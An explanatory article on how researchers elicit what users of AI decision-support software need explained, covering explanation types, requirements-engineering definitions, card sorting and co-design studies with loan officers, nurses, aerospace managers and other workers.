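# Asking users what AI decision support should explain: card sorting, co-design and disclosure requirements

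## What is an explanation need?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, recommendation or ranking to use in a decision. Doctors, judges, hiring managers and loan officers use such systems, and they often need information about the software that its developers did not think to provide. One line of research tries to identify this information by asking people, observing them or designing with them. This is called elicitation, and it draws on explainable AI (XAI), which develops techniques for making a model's behaviour understandable, and on requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that determines what a system has to do.

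Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The software relies on a model fitted to the bank's past loans, and a loan officer can overrule it. If the officer accepts the recommendation, the applicant will want to know, in the phone call that follows, why the bank turned her down and what would change the result. The officer's screen shows only the word "refuse", which isn't enough to answer her questions or to judge beforehand whether the refusal is sound. An officer who can't judge that can only pass the recommendation on.

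An explanation need is something a person must know about an AI system or its output to do their task, whether or not they ask for it. Suppose the applicant is self-employed and the model was built from the bank's past loans, which went almost entirely to salaried people. That fact bears directly on whether the loan officer should overrule the software, so the officer needs to know it even if they never think to ask where the model came from.

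### Kinds of explanation

In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of studies with human subjects, Ma (2024) divides explanations into local ones, which concern a single prediction, and global ones, which concern the whole model.

A natural local answer to "why?" is a list of the inputs that weighed most. For example, low income and a short credit history lowered the result, while a steady address raised it. In a simple model, such as a linear regression, anyone can read these weights directly from the model. For an opaque model, a separate technique has to estimate them, for instance by altering the inputs slightly and recording how the output changes.

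Such a list still leaves the applicant without a next step. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of Alice, whose bank has refused her a mortgage. "CreditScore was too low" explains the refusal but not what she could do about it. A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the result to change. In the loan example of *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant earning £30,000 is told that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The usual aim is to find the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that gives the desired result, but the same paper notes that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the nearest one. An applicant who cannot raise her income might be able to pay off a credit card. The Alice example also makes explicit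 that the advice holds only if the model stays the same until she applies again. If the bank refits its model before then, she could follow the loan officer's advice and still be refused.

Similar past cases are another kind of explanation. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe a loan officer who checks a recommendation to approve by looking at similar applicants whom the bank approved. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) points out that knowing a rejected applicant resembles another may help an AI scientist validate the model, but it does little for the applicant.

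Another kind of information is confidence, usually the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction. Ma notes that confidence does not directly explain how or why a prediction came about, though it can help a person decide whether to rely on it. A person has more reason to review a refusal made with 51% confidence than one made with 98%. The last kind is general facts about the system: which inputs it uses, what data its makers trained it on, and how often it is right. Developers usually estimate accuracy on data they have held back for testing, so the figure for next month's applicants may differ.

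Many of these are post-hoc explanations, which a separate technique produces after the model has given its output. A post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong. A faithful explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, contrast it with "made up stories". Arya and colleagues assume that a bank's final loan decision comes from a mixture of data-driven models and business rules, as is typical of deployed systems. If a business rule caused the refusal, even a faithful explanation of the model gives the applicant the wrong reason.

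### Asking, liking, helping, owing

Asking a few dozen loan officers which of these explanations they want is not enough to establish their explanation needs, because what a person asks for, what they like, what helps them and what somebody owes them are different things. Studies in this area differ in which of these they measure.

Explicit requests are the easiest explanation needs to count. In *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) define an explanation need as "a knowledge gap that a user intends to close" and count it only where the user asks a question or otherwise expresses the need. They examined 1,730 reviews of eight apps. One coder marked 130 reviews, and 77, or about 5% of the total, remained after two more coders had checked them and the group had discussed the doubtful ones. In one example, a user could not understand why their credit score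 had risen ten points over three months and then dropped seven. These reviews are good evidence that some people want an explanation badly enough to write about it in public. They provide very little evidence about the people who wrote the other 95%, who may have understood everything or misunderstood something without noticing.

People can also ask for explanations they don't need. Obaidi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, describe a "why-not mentality" in which people who are asked whether they would like an explanation tend to say yes because they see no downside. But unnecessary explanations take time to read and can make software harder to use.

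The type of explanation people like can change from case to case. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), 54 participants ranked three types of explanation for each of 15 loan scenarios, some with an approval and some with a refusal. The number who ranked one particular type second ranged from 8 in some scenarios to 31 in another. So even within lending, there is probably no single type that applicants prefer. Even a stable preference would not show that the explanation worked. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish genuine understanding from the mere feeling of having understood, and a fluent explanation can produce that feeling without the understanding.

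An explanation helps if the person does the task better with it. One concern is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) lists better decisions among the possible effects of explanations, but also records that explanations can lead users to agree with incorrect suggestions. An officer might well ask for reasons and like them, but an officer who sees "refuse" with three reasons under it may be less inclined to question a bad refusal than one who sees "refuse" alone.

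The bank's duty to explain is a separate matter again, because it does not depend on anyone's wishes. The applicant does not operate the software, so in the terms Chazette and colleagues adopt she is an affected party, while the officer is a user. The law may entitle her to an explanation even if she never asks for one and it would not help her get a loan. The European Union's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, refers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The reverse also happens. Details of the model might help her a great deal, but the bank might refuse to disclose them on the grounds that they are a trade secret or would let people game the system.

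An explanation need, meaning something a person must know to do their task, is the closest of the four to what helps them. It can overlap with the other three, and researchers often have to infer it from them because requests and preferences are much easier to collect than evidence of better decisions.

### Two definitions from requirements engineering

To build to an explanation need, engineers have to write it down in a form that somebody can check. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) complained that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. (A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the system, such as security, rather than a particular function.) They hoped that a clearer notion would eventually allow a standard certification process. In their template, a requirement names the system S, the target group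 G that has to understand it, the context C in which the group receives the explanation, and the aspect Y of an explanandum X (the thing that needs explaining) that the explanation must make clear.

Two years later, Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers, debated the competing definitions with six philosophers and psychologists, and chose a different wording. They call a system S explainable to an addressee A, on an aspect X and in a context C, if and only if an explainer E gives A a body of information I that enables A to understand X in C.

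The two definitions share some letters and use them differently, so it helps to fill them in for the loan officer.

| Part of the definition | Köhl and colleagues | Chazette and colleagues | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | S | S | The bank's loan software |
| Who has to understand | Target group G | Addressee A | G: the bank's loan officers. A: the officer with this file |
| The situation | Context C | Context C | A few minutes before the phone call, with power to overrule |
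| What needs explaining | Aspect Y of explanandum X | Aspect X of S | The recommendation to refuse (X, for Köhl and colleagues), and in particular what would reverse it (their Y; the X of Chazette and colleagues) |
| Who or what explains | Not in the template | Explainer E | The part of the software that writes to the officer's screen |
| What the explainer gives | Not in the template | Information I | "Income £30,000. At £45,000 the recommendation would be to approve." |

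Chazette and colleagues object that the earlier work makes explainability a matter of access to explanations and "leaves open what exactly is to be explained". X and Y are in the template to specify exactly that, so the objection is best read as a complaint that engineers aren't told what could go into them. Chazette and colleagues supply a list from the literature: the system in general, its reasoning, its inner logic, the model's internals, its intention, its behaviour, its decision, its performance, and its knowledge about the user or the world. Each of these gives a different requirement for the loan software. For example, software that meets the requirement to explain its performance may still leave the officer with nothing to say on the phone.

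Earlier definitions already include something like the explainer. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares published definitions, among them Köhl and colleagues' fuller account of an explainable system, which includes a "means M" that must be able to produce the explanation. Bohlender and Köhl, in a closely related paper, allow this means to be the system itself, another system or a human expert. Naming the explainer is still useful at the bank, because the definition applies there twice. On the phone, the applicant becomes A, the officer becomes E, and I is whatever the officer can tell her. The officer cannot pass on information that never appeared on the screen, so a requirement that considers only the officer's own decision could omit what the officer needs to explain it to the applicant.

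Both definitions depend on understanding, which is hard to measure. Chazette and colleagues point to questionnaires and usability tests. Bohlender and Köhl suggest looking at effects, such as whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading the explanation, but they warn that an engineer who is given the fix can remove the bug without understanding it. Likewise, the officer could read out the £45,000 figure over the phone without knowing whether it makes sense.

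Leue and colleagues want a stricter definition that requires the information to be provably correct and to contribute measurably to understanding. This would exclude unfaithful explanations by definition. But their argument that correctness is achievable relies on systems that engineers can model completely, and their examples are a smart coffee machine and a traffic management system. A post-hoc technique applied to an opaque credit model probably could not meet that standard.

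### Why developers write the explanations

Neither definition specifies who fills in the letters. In practice it has mostly been developers, mainly because the techniques began as their own tools for looking inside a model, finding its errors and satisfying themselves that it worked. Bohlender and Köhl observed in 2019 that existing XAI methods produced technical explanations for experts. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, still make much the same point about LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques for estimating which inputs mattered.

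Arya and colleagues at IBM built a toolkit of eight explanation algorithms. Its guide matches a loan officer with an algorithm that shows similar cases, a refused applicant with one that shows possible changes to their profile, and a bank executive with one that gives a simplified copy of the whole model. Arya and colleagues say that they present it this way for simplicity, and that more commonly a data scientist chooses the algorithm with the other person's needs in mind. Researchers have also translated the techniques into questions that a user might ask, in a list called the XAI question bank.

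Even when acting in good faith, a data scientist deciding what to explain chooses from what the techniques can output. Those outputs leave out some of what the officer needs to know, such as whether the software used the letter that the applicant attached to her form.

Sporsem and colleagues followed a Norwegian hospital project for 18 months. The project team had a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, and two of its members specialised in XAI. Their techniques did not give clinicians satisfactory explanations. A simple graph of the predictions won the clinicians over, as it let them compare the predictions with their own assessment. The evidence is thin (three clinicians, nine infants) and concerns the clinicians' trust, not whether their diagnoses improved. Still, it suggests that the specialists' first guess about what to explain was wrong,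 and that they found this out by showing prototypes to the people who would use them.

Card sorts and co-design sessions are deliberate attempts to find out earlier what users need explained. In a card sort, people group or rank cards that each name one item. In a co-design session, future users make designs themselves. Whether these methods can reveal what developers miss is an empirical question. Some users are overseers, who must check the system's output and intervene when it is wrong, and they can only do this with the information they get. They would need more than a list of wishes. They would need disclosure requirements, which are testable statements of what a system must tell a given group of people, and when. Whether the results of a card sort or co-design session can be turned into such requirements is a harder question.

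## How does a card sort show what people want explained?

Card sorting comes from the design of websites and other software, where designers use it to decide which pages or functions belong under the same menu heading. People sort cards labeled with these items into piles that make sense to them, and the designers build the menu from the piles. To study explanations, researchers instead label each card with a piece of information about an AI system, such as its past error rate, or a feature, such as a help page.

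A basic card sort shows which items people think belong together, but not which ones they need. Ten loan officers could all put "confidence score" and "past error rate" in the same pile and have no use for either. To learn what people want explained, researchers therefore have to add something, usually a ranking, groups that express a judgement (such as "helpful" and "unhelpful"), or a record of what people say while they sort.

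### Preparing and running the sort

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting Simulator*, divide card sorting into planning, data collection and analysis. Planning mostly means choosing and wording the cards, and they warn that even minor differences in either can significantly change the resulting groups. For example, "Why the system recommended refusal" and "Model logic" could refer to the same list of factors, but loan officers would probably put them in different piles.

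The deck also has to be short enough to sort in one sitting. With a long deck, researchers sometimes give each participant a random subset of the cards. According to *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?* (2025), most recommendations of this shortcut go back to a single 2005 conference poster, which does not seem to be publicly available and whose methods were not peer-reviewed. The shortcut may also lead participants to sort by different criteria, because they see different cards.

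The researchers then choose who makes the groups. In an open sort, participants make and name their own groups. In a closed sort, the researchers fix the groups beforehand. A hybrid sort lets participants use the researchers' groups or replace them with their own. The results of a closed sort are easier to count because everyone uses the same groups, but participants can't object to the groups.

*Participatory eHealth development to support nurses in antimicrobial stewardship* (Wentzel, van Velsen and colleagues, 2014) describes an open sort in enough detail to follow each step. The researchers were building an application to help nurses in a Dutch hospital look up information about antibiotics. The project did not involve AI, but the nurses needed the information for a task where mistakes are dangerous. Ten nurses each received 42 cards printed with parts of protocols and reference documents.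 Working one at a time with a researcher, they sorted the cards into groups that seemed logical to them, named each group, and thought aloud as they went.

Thinking aloud matters because two people can make the same pile for different reasons. One loan officer might group the confidence score with the error rate because both help her decide whether to trust the software, while another might group them because she would ignore both.

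If a nurse made only two piles, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", the researcher encouraged the nurse to divide them further. That makes sense for designing a menu, since nobody could use one with only those two headings. But those two piles come close to showing what the nurse wants explained, so a researcher studying explanation needs should record them before asking for smaller piles.

### From piles to groups

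To analyze an open sort, researchers start with pairs of cards. In an invented example, ten loan officers sort four cards: confidence score, past error rate, similar cases and main factors.

| Officers (invented) | Their piles |
|---|---|
| 4 | Confidence score and past error rate; similar cases and main factors |
| 3 | Confidence score, similar cases and main factors; past error rate alone |
| 2 | Confidence score and past error rate; similar cases alone; main factors alone |
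| 1 | Confidence score and main factors; past error rate and similar cases |

For each pair of cards, the researcher counts how many officers put the two in the same pile. Six of the ten officers put the confidence score with the past error rate, so that pair gets 60%. The percentages for all pairs form a table called a similarity matrix.

| Share who paired the cards (invented) | Past error rate | Similar cases | Main factors |
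|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Past error rate | | 10% | 0% |
| Similar cases | | | 70% |

Clustering software turns the matrix into groups. It starts with every card on its own and merges the closest pair, which is similar cases and main factors at 70%. It then works out how close this new group is to each remaining card, commonly by taking the average. The confidence score is 30% close to similar cases and 40% close to main factors, so it is 35% close to the group. The past error rate is 5% close to the group. The highest figure left is the 60% between the confidence score and the past error rate, so the software merges those two next. Finally, it joins the two groups at the average of the four pairs between them: (30 + 40 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 20%.

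The software draws these merges as a tree, called a dendrogram, and the researcher decides where to cut it. A cut between 20% and 60% leaves two groups, which the researcher might name "whether to trust it" and "why this applicant". A cut at 65% leaves three, because the confidence score and the error rate have not yet merged.

Only four of the ten officers made the two piles in the two-group answer. Three others put the three facts about this applicant's case together and set apart the error rate, which describes the whole system. This division between local and global explanations is also reasonable, but the two-group answer doesn't show it.

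Researchers make even more of the decisions in real sorts. Wentzel and colleagues chose a solution with 16 groups because it contained the fewest illogical combinations, then merged small and closely related groups until they had seven. Within these seven groups, the average share of nurses who put two cards together ranged from 28% to 60%. The lowest average was for a group of five cards called "properties". In that group, 80% of the nurses put the cards on extra check-ups and blood tests together, so the other nine pairs must have averaged about 22%. The group therefore reflects the researchers' decisions more than the nurses' sorting. MeasuringU's *10 Things to Know about Card Sorting* calls the reading of dendrograms "notoriously subjective", especially where people disagree.

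One of the seven groups is relevant to needs. The nurses agreed fairly well, at 60%, on seven cards that ended up under "medical/for the physician". A closed sort would have missed this unless the researchers had thought to offer such a group. But the group reflects how the nurses saw their job, which may be narrower than what the job requires. Later in the same session, one nurse said of laboratory results that nurses "do not pay attention to these things", although the project aimed to help nurses notice problems and alert physicians. Similarly, a loan officer might put the error rate in a pile called "for the IT department" and still need it to judge a refusal.

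### How many people a sort needs

Most advice about sample size for card sorts goes back to one experiment. Tullis and Wood (2004) had 168 people sort 46 cards, then drew smaller samples from the results to see how closely each matched the full set. With 30 people, the correlation was 0.95. Scheid (2004), in *Card Sorting*, quotes figures that the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen published the same year: 0.90 with 15 people, 0.95 with 30 and 0.98 with 60. Nielsen was comfortable stopping at 15. Tullis and Wood, quoted in *Merging Methodologies*, thought going beyond 20 to 30 might not be cost-effective.

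These correlations measure stability, or how closely the similarity matrix from a small sample matches the one from a large sample. A deck that leaves out everything important can produce a stable matrix with as few participants as a good deck. The correlations also come from one deck, so they may be too high for a topic on which people disagree more.

Closed sorts usually report the share of people who put a card in a given group, and ordinary margins of error apply. In MeasuringU's example, 32 of 70 people put a card in one group, so the share among all users is probably between 35% and 58%. A similar calculation gives roughly 55% to 93% for 12 of 15 people, and 42% to 85% for 10 of 15. A sort with 15 people therefore can't establish that a card with 12 votes is more popular than a card with 10.

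Language models can sort cards more cheaply than people can, and Kuric and colleagues tested how far they can replace human participants. They compared groupings made by several models with the results of 28 real studies, which had 1,399 participants in total. The models reproduced the most prominent patterns reasonably well, but their placement of individual cards differed from people's, and their sorts were less diverse. Kuric and colleagues recommend using models for quick feedback on a draft deck, as a supplement to real participants. In the loan example, a simulation would probably reproduce the two tidy groups but miss how the three officers who sorted differently arranged their cards.

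### Fifteen managers in aerospace manufacturing

In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) used a closed sort to ask directly about AI explanations. The participants were 15 professionals at one large aerospace company with sites in France, Germany, Spain and the UK. The researchers chose them for their managerial roles and because they were likely to use AI-based decision-support systems in future. Two of the five authors work in Airbus's AI research department.

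The researchers took the cards from the academic literature. They identified four categories of features that might affect explainability (transparency, user support, interface design, and communication and language) and picked items within each. Two company experts, both involved in AI research and development, reviewed the items in two rounds of discussion, which left 15 cards. Future users did not write or reject any cards at this stage.

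Participants dragged each card into one of three fixed groups, according to whether the feature enhances, is neutral to, or hinders the explainability of a planning and scheduling system. They explained their choices aloud, and the researchers recorded and analysed the comments. Participants then ranked the cards within each group by importance, with 1 the most important. Seven sessions took place in person in Hamburg, three of them through an interpreter, and eight took place online.

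The table lists the cards in the order of their median rank within the "enhances" group.

| Card | Enhances | Neutral | Hinders | Median rank within "enhances" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency of algorithms | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity of interface design | 11 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| System feedback on user inputs | 12 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Use of technical jargon | 1 | 4 | 10 | 4 (one person) |
| Consistency of decision outcomes | 12 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
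| Detailed reporting features | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Real-time explanation of choices | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Visual aids, like charts or graphs | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Tooltips or help sections | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Contextual information on data | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Decision rationale documentation | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6.5 or 7 |
| Error messages and guidance | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6.5 or 7 |
| User guide and documentation | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6.5 or 7 |
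| Tutorial or training sessions | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Users' testimonials or case studies | 4 | 9 | 2 | 8.5 |

Of the 225 placements, 135 were "enhances", 65 "neutral" and 25 "hinders". Tooltips, error guidance, consistent outcomes and feedback on user inputs tied for the most "enhances" placements, with 12 each. Most of these would improve any software, and only consistent outcomes has much to do with how an AI system reaches its recommendations.

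The large share of "enhances" placements is less informative than it looks, because every card except jargon names something that sounds desirable. Only 15 of the 210 placements of those fourteen cards were "hinders". One participant said it was "nice to have" tutorials, even though people rarely use them, which resembles the "why-not mentality" that Obaidi and colleagues describe. Participants also seem to have understood "explainability" in different ways. One said that it "doesn't depend on the interface", although 11 of the 15 participants put clarity of interface design under "enhances".

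The published numbers contain some errors. The summary statistics give 9 as the most "hinders" placements for any card, but the table has 10 for jargon. Ten is almost certainly right, because every row of the table adds up to 15, and Morandini and colleagues mention in their discussion that four people called jargon neutral and one thought it helped, which leaves ten. Replacing the 10 with a 9 gives exactly the summary's mean of 1.60 and standard deviation of 2.23, so the researchers probably calculated them from an earlier count. Their averages for the four categories don't match the table either (11.25 "enhances" placements per card for user support, versus 10.75 in the table), though the order of the categories stays the same.

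### Was transparency the top priority?

In their abstract, Morandini and colleagues call transparency of algorithms the highest-priority feature, and they describe its median rank of 2 as "strong consensus". But participants ranked only the cards they had put under "enhances", and only five people put transparency there. Eight called it neutral and two thought it a hindrance, so their opinions did not count towards the median. This selection effect can push any card to the top of the list as long as a few people rank it highly.

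The ranks also come from lists of different lengths. The average participant put nine cards under "enhances", but somebody ranked testimonials thirteenth, so at least one list had 13 cards or more. If one manager puts three cards under "enhances" and ranks transparency last, and another puts 13 there and ranks it third, both give it a 3, although the first considers it the least important of the three and the second prefers it to ten others. If the people who chose transparency happened to have short lists, it would get a good median for that reason alone. Morandini and colleagues offer to share their raw data, which would show whether this happened.

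Counting how many of the 15 people put a card in their top three is a fairer comparison because it includes everyone. At most five people put transparency in their top three. Eleven people ranked clarity of interface design, with a median rank of 3, so at least six put it in their top three. Twelve ranked feedback on user inputs, with a median of 3.5, so six put it in their top three. Both cards come out ahead of transparency, but the differences are too small to establish an order from a sample of 15.

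The count of five people who ranked transparency of algorithms may not be exact. The table shows seven people placing contextual information under "enhances", but the reported median of their ranks is 5.5, which is impossible with seven whole-number ranks. The ranks may therefore come from a slightly different count than the table. The published average for the transparency category also implies three more "enhances" placements than the table shows. Even if all three were for transparency of algorithms, seven of the 15 people would still have left it out of the ranking.

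Decision rationale documentation, the abstract's third priority, had a median rank of 6.5 or 7. Nine other cards had better median ranks, even leaving out the one person who ranked jargon.

The table does show that a minority of these managers valued transparency highly and most did not think it made a difference. Some of this disagreement may come from the card itself. Morandini and colleagues meant it to cover the inner workings and logic of the algorithms, but one participant who favoured transparency wanted "clear explanations on why this decision is suggested". That participant was asking for the reasons behind one recommendation, which a description of the algorithm might not provide. A developer who relied on the headline alone could build the wrong explanation.

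### What nobody wrote on a card

A closed sort can't reveal a need that isn't on a card. None of the 15 aerospace cards mentions how confident the system is in a recommendation, how often it has been wrong, or what would change its answer. A manager deciding whether to follow a proposed schedule could well need all three. One participant came close to asking for this kind of information, saying that documentation was important because "you need to know the limitations of the system". In the results, that need can only appear as support for documentation.

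The choice of cards also shaped the comments. Morandini and colleagues coded the comments inductively, letting themes emerge instead of fixing them in advance. They report that no significant new themes appeared towards the end, which they take as a sign that the sample was sufficiently representative. But the themes matched the four categories from which they had drawn the cards, as one would expect when every comment is a reaction to a card. They also present the demand for error messages and feedback as a new perspective, although both were in the deck.

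Card sorting is rarely used to discover needs. Kip, Keizer and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Human-Centered eHealth Development*, reviewed 160 papers on health technology that followed one development framework. Nine used card sorting, eight in the design phase and one in the early phase, when researchers investigate users and their circumstances. Of the 70 papers that used interviews, 41 used them in that early phase. These developers mostly used card sorts to organise content they had already chosen.

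The simplest remedy is to add blank cards. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 laypeople to select, rank and combine cards showing 12 forms of explanation, and also let them use blank cards. *The AI-DEC* (2024), a set of cards for designing explanations, includes a "Design your own!" card.

 A blank card only helps, though, if the person notices that something is missing while looking at a dozen finished suggestions.

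The printed cards still set the range of what people consider. Jin and colleagues based theirs on existing XAI techniques because users who design freely may ask for something that nobody can build. Their deck includes the system's certainty, performance and training data, all of which the aerospace deck lacks. But a deck based on existing techniques omits any explanation those techniques can't provide.

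Another remedy is to hold an open round before people see any of the researchers' categories, and make the cards from what they say. Wentzel and colleagues did the first part of this. Before the sort, they gave nurses short scenarios, such as a 55-year-old woman admitted with suspected pneumonia, and asked what information they would need, where they would get it and when. The nurses wrote their answers on sticky notes, such as "Is Mrs. Jansen allergic to something". Researchers could copy notes like this onto cards word for word.

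The 42 cards, however, came from protocols and reference documents, which contain nothing about Mrs. Jansen. The team had postponed information about individual patients because connecting the databases was too costly and complicated for a prototype. That may have been sensible, but the card sort alone doesn't show that nurses had asked for this information. Researchers who remove a card because the system can't yet provide the information should therefore record the request.

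Cards written by users still leave out whatever users don't know to ask about. After the nurses' sort, a microbiologist and a pharmacist suggested further content, and the team added groups for it. A deck for loan officers would need similar additions. An officer who doesn't know that the bank built its model almost entirely from loans to salaried people won't write a card about it, so someone who knows the data has to write that card.

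## How do people design explanations in a co-design session?

People in a co-design session usually sketch a screen or make a rough model of one. A loan officer drawing a screen must decide what it shows and when, and while deciding she may notice that she needs something nobody has offered her.

Co-design grew out of participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s. Trade unions worried that managers would use computers to deskill jobs or cut them, and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union to help its members form their own view of new systems. In the UTOPIA project of the 1980s, researchers and Nordic graphic workers designed tools for newspaper page layout, partly by trying out cheap mock-ups. These projects were based on the claim that workers should have a say in tools that change their work. Sessions on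 AI explanations still use mock-ups, but participants often have no say in whether anyone builds what they design.

### The steps of a session

A session needs a scenario because people find it hard to say in the abstract what they would like explained. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes scenarios for perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. Each scenario includes a short account of the case and a recommendation from an imaginary AI system. The researchers added explanations in three formats for the perfusionists to comment on. In the loan example, the scenario could include a self-employed applicant, a recommendation to refuse the loan and a phone call due in five minutes. Some researchers have participants do the task first, as in the exam-grading workshops of *Design Considerations for Human Oversight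 of AI* (2025).

For *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) ran two online sessions of about two hours, each with four doctors, on software that recommends confirming or rejecting a prescription. They wanted explanations that would help doctors calibrate their trust, which means following the software when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong.

A researcher first gave a ten-minute talk about AI decision tools and the mistakes that earlier participants had made with explanations. For the next 25 minutes, the doctors discussed how such software could help them, using a mock-up of the prescription tool and digital cards that described types of explanation. Each doctor then spent 40 minutes sketching alone on a blank page. Working alone makes it harder for one confident colleague to set the design for everybody. In the last 45 minutes, the doctors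 presented their sketches and criticised one another's ideas. In other sessions, a small group also draws a joint design and revises it after hearing comments.

After the session, the researchers analyse their recordings, sketches and notes by labelling passages and drawings that concern the same thing and grouping the labels into themes. One doctor wanted the patient's age and smoking habits at the top of the explanation. Another wanted a single value for everything to do with smoking, and a third wanted to see only reasons with an influence of at least 15%. Naiseh and colleagues put all three requests under "control", meaning that users can adjust what the explanation shows. The label fits, but a developer who read only the theme might build a settings menu, when the third doctor mainly wanted a shorter list.

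### Sixteen workers and a deck of design cards

In *The AI-DEC*, by Lee, Lee and Mutlu, participants work from 20 printed cards instead of a blank page, each card showing one element of an explanation. The cards cover four dimensions: content, modality (the form it takes), frequency and direction (who can respond to whom). These dimensions come from a theory of how manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers communicate. Each dimension also has a "Design your own!" card.

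The participants were 16 workers in the United States who had used decision-support software at work for at least three months: six in health care, five in finance and five in what Lee and colleagues call management. Each worked alone with a researcher for about an hour. They went through the XAI question bank and chose the five question categories that mattered most to them. They then combined as many cards as they liked into explanations, described how these would fit into their working day, and gave their opinion of the cards.

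One participant, H6, was a 46-year-old radiologist who used software that helps detect abnormalities in medical images. He designed two explanations because he thought experts and trainees on his team needed different things.

| Dimension | Printed cards | H6's design for experts | H6's design for trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | System metrics; endorsement; counterfactual; causation; subgoals and breakdown; compare and contrast; examples | Alternative possibilities, metrics, rankings | Causation, metrics, examples |
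| Modality | Metaphor; badges; lists; abstraction and summary; natural language; icons and pictures; diagrams and graphs | List | Lists, diagrams, natural language |
| Frequency | Once at a specific time; progressive disclosure; on demand | On demand | After each output |
| Direction | One-way; two-way; multi-way | One-way | Two-way, so that trainees can ask questions |

The expert version gives radiologists a second check that helps them rule out other possibilities, and is otherwise unobtrusive. The trainee version teaches by going through the factors behind the output. H6 also used a blank card to add a list of possible outcomes ranked by probability, and wanted to see where the patient fell in the distribution of each.

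The two designs are much more specific than a set of cards marked "helpful". They set out who gets the information, in what form and when, which is most of what a developer would need to start building. But H6 worked alone, so the trainee version is an experienced radiologist's idea of what trainees need, without a trainee's input. His expert version also has a risk he may not have considered, because it appears only on demand and an expert who is confident but wrong has little reason to ask for it.

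F2, a loan officer, designed an explanation close to what the applicant in the earlier example would want to hear about on the phone. He wanted "test functions" that let him change an input and see how the result changed, such as whether the borrower could get a larger loan. He also wanted to see the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and credit score, along with saving strategies and other loan options. He described his job as advising borrowers on how to move forward. He and the other finance workers entered the customer's details and received a definitive decision from the software, so an explanation that helped him judge whether to overrule it would have been less useful. An officer who could overrule the decision might have chosen different cards.

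### Performance and autonomy

Lee and colleagues sorted the designs into six themes and asked whether each supported workers' performance (the quality and efficiency of their work) or their autonomy (their freedom to make decisions). Health workers mostly designed for performance. For example, an emergency physician wanted reasons to help her check whether the software was correct, a way to send corrections back, and a list of what had been fixed. Management workers mostly designed for autonomy, and finance workers wanted both.

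Lee and colleagues connect this pattern to how much the software decides. In the hospitals, it gave advice and the clinician made the decision. The lending software had the authority to approve applications. The management systems had the most authority, for instance over who worked which shift.

This is plausible, but the label "management" is misleading for two of the five people in that group. They were crew members at a multinational chain, and the software made their schedules, so it is not surprising that they wanted more control. All five finance workers used the same kind of system, too. With five or six people in each field, the study can't separate the effect of the field from the effect of the software's authority. Radiologists whose software issued diagnoses without them might also have designed for autonomy.

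Some of the autonomy designs also go beyond providing information. One crew member, M1, wanted the system to share some of its responsibilities with people. Another, M2, wanted it to report what it had done and what was blocking it whenever it was uncertain, so that a worker could step in. M2's design requires an explanation, because nobody can step in without knowing what has gone wrong. M1's is closer to what the Scandinavian unions demanded, and no explanation would satisfy it if the software still made all the decisions.

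Thirteen of the 16 workers said that the cards helped turn abstract preferences into practical designs. However, they were talking to the people who had made the cards, and nobody designed an explanation without the cards for comparison. Lee and colleagues did not build or test the explanations, so we don't know whether trainees would learn anything from H6's design or whether borrowers would get better advice from F2's.

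### Designs that go beyond the model

Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining It Your Way*, gave participants far more time and did not use cards. Five unemployment consultants spent a day with five researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia. The consultants already used OTT, software that predicts how likely an unemployed person is to find a job within 180 days and lists the factors that influence the prediction.

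In the morning, the consultants worked in two small groups. They invented a typical colleague, mapped her working day and listed the problems she would run into. In the afternoon, each group chose one problem, drew a solution on paper, showed it to the other group and revised it. Both groups chose the problem that users do not know how to interpret what OTT shows them. One consultant said she would not use a prediction in a client meeting if she couldn't explain the reasons for it.

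Both groups also drew much the same solution. Clicking a factor opens a pop-up with a short text and a suggestion for the client, and the consultant can add the suggestion to the client's action plan with one more click. The groups wanted text because their software already showed so many graphics. A data scientist choosing among charts would probably have missed this, because it comes from knowing the job.

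The consultants wrote sample texts for the pop-up. One states that, statistically, a person without a driving licence has a lower chance of finding work in a rural area. Another says that fewer workplaces are within the client's reach, which is a causal claim. OTT is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees fitted to past records, and at best it can support the statistical statement. The causal claim is probably true, but somebody would have to write it from their knowledge of the labour market. The software would then present a sensible explanation of rural unemployment as the reason for its prediction, which would misrepresent how OTT works.

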